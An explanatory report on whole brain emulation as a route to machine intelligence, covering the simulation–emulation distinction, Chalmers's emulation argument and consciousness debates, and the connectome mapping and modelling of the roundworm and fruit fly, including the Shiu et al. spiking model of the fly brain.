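# Copying biological brains as a route to artificial intelligence, and the argument from evolution's trial and error

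## What copying a brain means, and how it differs from designing AI

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed route to machine intelligence. Researchers would scan the structure of one particular brain in detail and write a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. A second proposal is to produce the brain biologically, by cloning an animal or growing nerve tissue from cells. Both differ from the route that produced today's chatbots, whose designers wrote a learning procedure and ran it on data without copying any brain.

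A brain is a working design that natural selection has tested over hundreds of millions of years. Someone copying a brain therefore doesn't need to understand the design to reproduce it. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) includes this point in its description of the project.

Nobody has yet copied a brain in full. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, found whole-brain models of a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly, but judged none of them fully biologically accurate.

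### Neurons, spikes and wiring

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, most of which are tiny gaps. A spike arriving at the gap releases a chemical that crosses it and shifts the voltage of the next cell. Excitatory synapses make that cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones make it less likely. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and most of them think it is the main physical basis of learning.

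A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses for an adult fruit fly, 70 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. Even a perfect connectome is static. It does not show how readily each neuron fires, or the neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the responses of many neurons at once and can make the same wiring behave differently.

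To run a brain on a computer, modellers replace each neuron with a formula. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and spikes at a threshold. Its voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane, V_rest the voltage at rest and τ the time over which charge leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. This is a "point neuron", because it ignores the cell's shape. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate a voltage for every one.

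### Training a model, scanning a brain, growing one

Artificial neural networks take their name and a rough idea from this biology. Their units add up weighted inputs and pass on a number, usually without spikes or cell types. Designers choose the architecture (how many units to use and how they connect) and the learning rule. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with random weights. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or part of a word, and the program compares this prediction with what came next. A method called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The predictions become very good after training on enormous quantities of text, and no one measures a neuron at any point in the process. Schons, in *Building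 Brains on a Computer*, compares the result to an aeroplane, which flies with jet engines and a metal frame and has no feathers or wing muscles.

Brain models have adjustable numbers too, and Schons estimates that a single digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds. Modellers also use computers to fit these numbers, but unlike AI designers, they fit them to maps and recordings of real nerve tissue, which only a few thousand laboratories in the world can produce. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to knowing the weights of an artificial network. The comparison is useful but understates the neuroscientist's difficulty. An engineer can read every weight from a file and already has the exact formula that uses them, while a neuroscientist has to extract the weights from tissue and is still working out the formula.

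The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) outlines one way of doing the extraction in *The Singularity*. A laboratory freezes a brain, works through it layer by layer, records the neurons and their connections, and loads everything into a computer model. The procedure destroys the original. If it worked, the result would be a copy of one individual at one moment, with whatever memories its synapses held.

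Cloning copies the genome, which is a set of instructions for growing a brain, rather than the brain itself. The clone's neurons form their own connections during development and keep changing with experience, so the clone has none of the donor's memories. Cloning doesn't require a brain scan or a neuron model because the clone grows living neurons. Growing brain tissue in a dish doesn't require them either, but the tissue lacks a normal body or upbringing to shape it.

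Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving it yields more intelligent systems, and he doubts that biological reproduction or brain emulation qualifies. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more exact copy of the brain. Its owners could run it on faster hardware, run many at once or modify it, but those steps go beyond copying. Machine learning seems extendible to him because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

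### Simulation and emulation

People who model brains often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al., 2025) distinguishes them. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal processes at a chosen level of biological detail.

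Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom brought the distinction between simulation and emulation from computer science in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A footnote defines both terms formally. Suppose a system takes an input I, updates its internal state x by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

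Taken strictly, this test would exclude brains. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and a network of only three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original brain might have done.

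The survey's own illustration is a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model would learn the statistical patterns of the text and could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, and it would most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The trouble with the diary is how little information it holds: a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. (People invent memories as well, so a faithful emulation would sometimes do so too, but it should do it where the original would have.)

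Schons calls large language models successful brain simulations in his guide, and brain simulators "in a sense" in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026). But in his essay on building brains he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. That reason fails under the definition above, which allows a simulation to have any architecture. A better reason to hesitate to call them simulations is that a general-purpose chatbot does not match the outputs of any particular brain.

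Zanichelli and colleagues also define a minimal brain emulation and count any model that falls short of it as only a simulation. Schons uses a stricter working list of criteria for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation.

| | Minimal brain emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Approximately all neurons | All neurons |
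| Wiring | Accurate connectome at synapse level | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diversity of cell types | Diverse neural and non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Detailed multi-compartment neurons |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | Not listed | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
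| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

A model that never learns anything could still count as an emulation under the minimal list of requirements. Meeting those requirements also doesn't make a model accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate measurement of how closely a model's predictions match the animal.

"Whole brain" also needs a numerical threshold, and the two editions of the survey give different ones. The full text requires a model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the website requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A 2024 fruit fly model has a little over 127,000 of roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91%, so it meets only the first threshold. This report uses the 90% threshold from here on.

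### Recording, mapping and modelling

An emulation depends on three capabilities. The first is recording the activity of neurons, which requires a living animal. Electrodes detect single spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. Calcium imaging uses genetic modification to make neurons glow when they are active, and can follow about a million cells in a mouse's cortex. It usually takes one to 30 readings a second, too slow to separate individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. No experiment has recorded a whole brain cell by cell. The best coverage Zanichelli and colleagues found was about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm.

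Mapping structure, the second capability, uses dead tissue. Technicians cut the brain into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Because the tissue is preserved, mapping does not have the time limits of recording from a live animal.

The third capability is modelling. The map determines which digital neurons connect, and the recordings help set the numbers in each neuron's formula. A virtual or robotic body then supplies the model with sensations and turns its activity into movement. The main weakness is a lack of suitable data. According to the survey's executive summary, reprinted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), maps and recordings from the same individual are rare, and passive recording often leaves several settings of a model equally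 possible. To narrow these down, experimenters need to switch particular neurons on or off and observe the effects.

Copying a brain does not require a theory of how it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a copyist needs only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how they change from moment to moment. On this view, the copyist need not know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. But Sandberg and Bostrom add that someone must know which data are relevant and understand enough about higher-level behaviour to test the result. Zanichelli and colleagues think only modelling and experiment together can settle which variables are essential. A team that omits a chemical signal the brain depends on may discover the mistake only when the model behaves incorrectly.

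### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers turns the prospect of copying into an argument that human-level AI is coming:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban.

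Chalmers supports the first premise with biology. Every organ appears to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. For the second, he argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, so it can also simulate any machine made of them, and that science keeps getting better at modelling biological systems. The third follows almost from the definitions, because an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour, and a system that behaves that way is intelligent in the sense used in the argument.

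Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. Sandberg and Bostrom base the case for emulation on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute any function that a physical process can. They concede that the thesis, even if true, would not show that computing a brain is feasible. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the brain's dynamics are computable in the relevant sense and, if they are, whether any buildable computer could run them. In practice, a simulation of microscopic physics also needs a starting state, and no law of physics provides a way to measure one in a living head.

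Some critics deny that a computer could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. He based this on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus held that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers believes that all these objections fail, but here he replies only that an AI need not be a conventional computer. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system using quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. Dreyfus denies that the brain follows symbolic rules, but his view allows for a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units.

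The reply works well against Dreyfus, because a neuron-by-neuron model contains no symbolic rules of thought. If Penrose is right, the reply still allows that AI may one day exist, but scanning a brain and running it as ordinary software will not produce it. Lucas is harder to answer, because his claim, as Chalmers reports it, is about all machines and so challenges the first premise.

John Searle and Ned Block accept that a brain could be emulated but deny that the emulation would have a mind. It might produce all the right outputs without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. Systems that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

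One objection is that if some part of the mind is non-physical and also steers the brain, as Descartes thought, an emulation might lack it. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a part but does not consider the matter entirely settled. The emulation argument shows at most that one route to AI exists, not that AI will first arrive that way. Chalmers also argues that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers probably can too.

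### Would the copy be conscious?

The stipulation about behaviour does not settle whether an emulation would be conscious. Biological theories, which Searle and Block favour, hold that only living tissue can have experiences, so an emulation could hold a conversation and feel nothing. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, whatever the material. Chalmers sides with the functionalists and bases his case on a thought experiment.

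Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person behaves as before and still reports normal experience. If the final, fully artificial system is not conscious, then consciousness either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that replacing one tiny component could end consciousness. He also finds fading implausible, because the person would be losing sight or colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He concludes that consciousness most probably persists throughout. A good simulation of a conscious brain would then be conscious, just as a good simulation of a computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

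The thought experiment assumes that perfect replacements are possible, so the doubts about computability apply to it too. A defender of biological theories can also accept the strange consequence and say that the person's reports have become false. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a more guarded functionalism. On this view, a film of a brain is not conscious, but calling a program a simulation does not show whether it is conscious. That depends on whether the physical machine running the program has the right internal causes and effects, including the right responses when someone intervenes on its parts. Good conversation is therefore not enough, and how the hardware works matters as well as what the software computes.

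Engineers can make progress without knowing whether a copied brain would have subjective experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", a copy that has such experiences, among their criteria of success, but they limit their roadmap to those concerning a brain's structure, activity and behaviour.

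## The roundworm, whose 302 neurons were mapped first

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long that lives for roughly two weeks. The hermaphrodite uses its 302 neurons to crawl, feed, sleep, follow chemical trails to food and learn to avoid smells it associates with harm. Biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, and an ordinary home computer can run a network of that size. If a wiring diagram were enough to copy a nervous system, someone should have copied this one long ago.

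### Making the map

White and colleagues worked from electron microscope photographs of sliced worms. They first tried to trace the neurons on a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. When that failed, they marked up printed photographs by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. The finished map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly from one cell to another. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates the cost at $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, or about $5 million for the whole animal. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron.

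White and colleagues pieced the 1986 map together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, assuming that all worms have much the same wiring. The map had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) combined the original data with new electron microscopy into a nearly complete map, and cautioned that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published corrected maps of both sexes and estimated the strength of each synapse by counting how many consecutive slices it spanned. Other groups have since mapped individual worms at several stages of development, and about ten separate brain maps now exist.

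### What the wiring diagram leaves out

A synapse on the map shows that one neuron can influence another, but often not whether it excites or inhibits it, and the size of a synapse is only a rough guide to its strength. Gene activity offers clues about whether a synapse excites or inhibits, because it reveals which chemicals a neuron makes and which receptors its partner has, but these clues can mislead. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) cites a warning from the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that wiring alone would not reveal the dynamics of even two connected neurons.

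Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and so does the signal they pass on. The leaky integrate-and-fire formula fits these cells poorly because it has a threshold and a reset, which they lack. To write a better formula, a modeller needs to know which ion channels (pores that let charged particles through the membrane) each neuron has and how those channels behave. Laboratories have measured this in only a small part of the nervous system.

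Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, into the surrounding fluid. These drift to any cell with a matching receptor, whether or not a synapse connects the two cells. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Some peptides act within seconds and others over hours.

Even two hermaphrodites of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Nobody knows how much this matters. If worms with such different connections behave alike, a copy may not need every synapse to be right. But a map combined from several worms could include connections that would never work together in one animal.

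### Measuring influence directly

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts one neuron's effect on another. They used a strain of worm engineered so that every neuron carried a protein that purple light switches on, a second protein for calcium imaging, and coloured labels that identify the cell. *TWISP*, the paper that introduced the strain, explains that the usual combinations of light-sensitive proteins work poorly across a whole nervous system. One problem is crosstalk, in which the light used to record neurons' activity also stimulates them.

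Randi and colleagues immobilised a worm under a microscope and aimed a beam at a single neuron for a third or half of a second. They recorded how the other neurons responded, then moved to another target 30 seconds later. They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, and includes activity from 186 of the 188 neurons there. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed a strict test for a consistent response. That is a lower bound, because many other pairs gave results too variable to classify.

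A signal can reach a neuron through intermediaries, so comparing these responses with a simple count of synapses would be unfair. Randi and colleagues therefore built a computer model of the network, taking the connection strengths from the wiring diagram, the signs from gene activity, and the timing from common assumptions. They then stimulated the model's neurons one by one. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones, but over all pairs the fit was very poor. Its R² was below 0, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average every time. In the experiment, a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse showed no influence at all.

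To find out why, they first let a program choose the strengths and signs of the existing connections that best matched the measurements. The fit improved but remained poor. They also repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release peptides and some other chemicals in the normal way. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, which suggests that signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. For example, stimulating a neuron called RID in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should hardly have reacted. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent.

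Peptides can't be the whole explanation, because the fit was still poor in the mutants. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions about how neurons respond over time may be wrong. Their result is strong evidence against relying on the wiring diagram plus the usual guesses, but it doesn't show that the same diagram would fail with correct formulas for every cell. The engineered worms also crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, instead of the normal 0.15, and stimulating one neuron at a time cannot show how several inputs combine. Even so, a simulation built from the measured responses predicted which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm better than either the synapse counts or the wiring-based model did.

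### Digital worms

People began building digital worms long before these measurements existed. OpenWorm, an open international collaboration, started in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) gives the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A 2018 overview, also called *OpenWorm*, describes how contributors joined c302, a neural model, to Sibernetic, a model of the soft body moving through fluid or gel. Few of the worm's ion channels had been studied, so the modellers filled the gaps with values from similar channels in other species. Signals ran only from the neurons to the body. The simulated worm managed basic crawling but could not follow a chemical trail, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn.

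*Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) models 279 neurons, about 92% of the total, and adds feedback from the body by converting the forces on it into changes in neural activity. When Shlizerman and Kim injected current into simulated neurons and applied forces to the simulated body, the model produced typical crawling movements. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines the same components to identify the pathways that lead from sensation to movement.

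*The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, points out two feedback loops that matter here: the body's position affects the neurons that control it, and moving through the world changes what the animal senses next. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes the surroundings as well as the body. It has 96 muscles and 136 neurons. The neurons are divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and have 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant, much as a real one does. Removing the synapses or gap junctions from the model impaired its forward movement.

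Much of BAAIWorm, including the cells' shapes and wiring, comes from measurement. But Zhao and colleagues checked their single-neuron models against electrical recordings from only five neurons, and estimated the settings of the others by grouping cells with similar functions. They did not measure the properties of the synapses either, but had a program adjust them until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, especially in the correlations between pairs of neurons. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the program had tuned the synapses to match such recordings, this error is better evidence of how well the tuning worked than of whether the model is right.

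BAAIWorm models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, or 45%, well short of the 90% threshold for a whole-brain model. It also leaves out neuropeptides, as do all the worm models in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons describes the behaviour of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm as limited and often inaccurate, though he considers both remarkable for their budgets. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, suggests that a model of this type could replace some slow animal experiments and guide the design of small, robust networks for robots. Replacing experiments would require a good copy of the worm, though robot design could benefit even from a poor one.

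### Fitting a model to half a nervous system

The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons at once. Atanas and colleagues (2023), for example, recorded about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 readings a second. To see why the missing half causes trouble, suppose that the next state of each neuron j is a weighted sum of the present states of all the neurons:

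x_j(t+1) = Σ_i w_ij x_i(t)

To model 302 neurons, the modeller must estimate about 90,000 weights w_ij. If half the neurons aren't recorded, half the terms in the sum of each neuron's inputs are missing, and a fitting program will distort the remaining weights to compensate. Suppose a hidden neuron C drives both A and B, and A responds slightly earlier. The fitted model may then contain a connection from A to B that doesn't exist. It can reproduce the recordings well and still fail to predict what happens when an experimenter stimulates A. The wiring diagram helps by excluding pairs that have no synapse, but it also excludes real influences carried by peptides.

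A complete recording would still leave some of this ambiguity if researchers did not stimulate the neurons. Each neuron has a recognisable identity, so researchers can pool data from many worms, but pooling blurs the differences between individuals.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worm's neural activity, without modelling its biophysics. The predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* extrapolates from how quickly errors fell as the training data grew, and estimates that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

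### Two readings of the record

Sceptics of brain emulation often cite the worm. Schons paraphrases their complaint as "Still no convincing digital worm", decades after its neurons were mapped. They ask why anyone should expect to emulate a larger brain when no one has succeeded with 302 neurons. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in the Harvard–MIT programme, draws a narrower conclusion in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. He thinks the failures show that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. He would add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves, and he still considers the worm the most promising place to start.

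Haspel and colleagues reply to the sceptics that OpenWorm was a big step in the right direction, but that no one had run experiments designed to supply the data a faithful simulation needs. The dates support them, since biologists first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, recordings from most of the brain came in the 2010s, and the atlas of Randi and colleagues appeared only in 2023. Money was also short. Grants for worm research usually pay for narrow questions about one gene or a few neurons, and no organisation exists to bring the work together. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called for an equivalent of the Allen Institute devoted to the worm.

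This is a good explanation of the failure so far, but it doesn't show that better data would bring success. The record rules out the simplest version of copying, which is to trace the wiring and simulate it. The design that evolution produced includes the worm's ion channels and peptides as well as its wiring, and anyone copying it has to find out which of these can be left out.

### Stimulating every neuron

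Haspel and colleagues propose to collect the missing data by stimulating every neuron, alone and in combination, while recording all the others. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of responding to light, so the average worm would have about two responsive neurons, in a random combination. They could then light the whole animal with a single flash instead of aiming at individual cells. Fluid channels would deliver paralysed worms to a microscope ten at a time, and colour labels would identify their neurons. Afterwards, technicians would map the wiring and key molecules of some of these worms.

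The purpose is to have a machine-learning model learn each neuron's input–output function, a rule for calculating its activity from the recent activity of the cells that influence it. The modellers would then connect these rules to a simulated body. Haspel and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that this requires about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That is 250 hours, though the paper prints it as 250 days. One automated set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year. In a test on an artificial network of 100 neurons, recording for longer helped somewhat, but stimulating neurons during the recording helped much more. The test network was simple and linear, however, and real neurons are not linear.

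Their standard of success is that a group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms should react to any stimulation as a group of real worms would, with the same spread of individual differences. A single model should also crawl forwards and backwards, turn, stop, feed, defecate and lay eggs, and a model of the male should mate. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay that proposes a similar programme, suggests checking predictions against living animals. For instance, researchers could delete an ion channel in the model and compare the result with a real worm whose genes they had edited to remove the same channel.

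Learning is not on the list because it takes longer than the planned recordings. A model could therefore pass the test without meeting Schons's criteria for a faithful emulation, which include the growth and pruning of connections. If the model failed despite good measurements of every neuron, the likely causes would be slower chemical changes, non-neuronal cells or combinations of inputs that the experiments had missed.

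Haspel and colleagues don't expect to repeat the procedure in a human cortex, where a neuron has around 10,000 inputs. They hope instead to learn from the worm how to predict a neuron's behaviour from a map labelled with each neuron's molecules, and apply that to brains in which scientists can map far more neurons than they can stimulate. It's uncertain how much would carry over, because most worm neurons don't spike and peptide signals may spread unusually well in an animal this small.

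## The fruit fly: whole-brain models built from a wiring diagram

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000 neurons in its brain, over 400 times as many as the roundworm has in its whole body. It walks, flies, courts and forms long-term memories. Many of its neurons spike, so the leaky integrate-and-fire formula suits them better than it suits the worm's. Biologists can breed flies in which light switches one chosen type of neuron on or off, so a modeller can test a prediction about a particular neuron in a living animal.

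### From a brain map to a map with a nerve cord

FlyWire, the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain, comes from one seven-day-old female. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) published it in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Software did most of the tracing, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting it, according to Mineault's newsletter essay *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* lists an earlier version of FlyWire with 127,978 neurons and a later one with 139,255. Most of the cells missing from the earlier version are light sensors in the eyes.

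The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This cord contains the motor neurons that control the legs and wings. The brain reaches them through more than 1,000 descending neurons, whose fibres run through the neck, and FlyWire contains only the upper part of each. Researchers had also mapped nerve cords, but from other flies, so they had to guess which fibre in one animal corresponded to which in another.

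The male central nervous system connectome closes that gap. The HHMI Janelia research campus made it with Google Research and the University of Cambridge. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) first described it in a preprint, and *Cell* published the work on 3 September 2026 (Infobae, *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca*, 2026). Seven electron microscopes scanned the brain and nerve cord of one male fly over 13 months, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. The map has 166,691 neurons, which Berg and colleagues sorted into 11,691 types.

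With the neck intact, a modeller can follow a signal from a sense organ to a motor neuron. HHMI Janelia illustrates this with a pathway that runs from light-sensing cells in the eye to a neuron called DNg13, which helps the fly move in response to what it sees. Signals also travel up from the cord to the brain, and Berg and colleagues found that the neurons in the neck combine information from several sources instead of simply passing it on. A brain-only model lacks these connections, so whoever attaches it to a body must invent them. Like the male map, a female map published in June 2026 by a team led from Harvard and Princeton also includes the cord, as AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reported.

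The male map is less complete than you would expect from its neuron count. The software detected 312 million points at which a neuron receives a signal, but only 40.1% of these connections join two neurons that proofreaders had checked. That is about 125 million, which is the number of synapses given in press reports. The other connections have at least one end on a fragment that nobody has attached to a checked neuron. A modeller can compensate for the losses by making every synapse somewhat stronger if they are spread evenly, but otherwise some circuits will be wrong.

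Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in at least one earlier map. Types that only males have, or that differ between the sexes, make up 4.8% of the neurons in the male's central brain. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with a partial map of another fly and found that the strong connections were largely the same, but the number of synapses in a connection was "surprisingly variable", even between two sides of the same brain. Evolution seems to have fixed the cell types and the main connections, while much of the rest varies from fly to fly. A model with slightly wrong synapse counts might therefore still behave like a fly, though not like the particular fly that was mapped.

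### One formula for every neuron

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the earlier version of FlyWire into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. They used the same formula and settings for every neuron, whatever its type. For each neuron i, the program tracks a voltage v_i and an input g_i, both in millivolts. The input adds up the effects of recent spikes from other neurons.

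dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

The first line is the leaky integrate-and-fire equation from the start of this report, with g_i in place of R·I. V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and T is the time over which the voltage leaks away, 20 milliseconds. The second line makes the input g_i fade over a time τ of 5 milliseconds (the earlier equation used τ for the voltage leak). When v_i reaches −45 millivolts, the program records a spike, resets the voltage to −52 millivolts and holds it there for 2.2 milliseconds.

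Neurons influence each other through the input. After neuron j spikes, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight w_ji to the input of each neuron i that j connects to:

w_ji = s_j × n_ji × 0.275 mV

Here n_ji is the number of synapses from j to i, which comes from the map. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The map does not show the sign directly, so Shiu and colleagues inferred it using software that predicts from the microscope images which chemical each synapse releases. They counted neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. The excitatory group includes the roughly 7% of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which are neuromodulators and do not fit either label well.

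The last factor, 0.275 millivolts, is the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. It is the only number that Shiu and colleagues tuned. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron for feeding fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map or from earlier experiments and models. By comparison, another fly model they mention, which was trained to perform a task, has 734 adjustable parameters.

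Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. When A's spike arrives, B's input jumps by 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 millivolts. B's voltage rises by much less, because it responds slowly and the input has mostly faded before the voltage catches up. If g_0 is the size of the jump and t the number of milliseconds since it happened, solving the two equations gives

v − V_rest = (g_0 / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

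The rise in B's voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.157 times g_0. For A alone the peak is 4.3 millivolts, so B reaches −47.7 millivolts and does not fire. If a second neuron with 100 excitatory synapses onto B spikes at the same moment, g_0 doubles to 55 millivolts, and B crosses the threshold about 4 milliseconds later. If a third neuron with 50 inhibitory synapses also spikes at that moment, g_0 falls to 41.25 millivolts, and B does not fire because it peaks at −45.5 millivolts, half a millivolt below the threshold.

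The model's neurons don't fire until the experimenter stimulates some of them. A real brain is always active, and its inhibitory neurons act largely by quieting cells that would otherwise fire. In the model, inhibiting a resting cell has no effect on the cells it signals to, which caused some of the model's errors.

### Feeding and grooming

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a jointed mouthpart. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, MN9 fired in all 100 runs. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The result therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring.

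Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten responded in the model, which correctly predicted that eight of them could activate MN9. The model was less accurate at predicting which neurons are necessary. Of five types that flies need in order to respond to sugar, only three reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced in the model.

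Predicting something nobody knows yet is a stricter test. Taste neurons labelled Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and biologists had suggested that this response attracts flies. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons did. Shiu and colleagues then bred flies whose Ir94e neurons could be activated with red light. The light made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar solution but did not stop them from responding to strong solution. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both solutions. These results matched the model's predictions of the effect and its relative strength.

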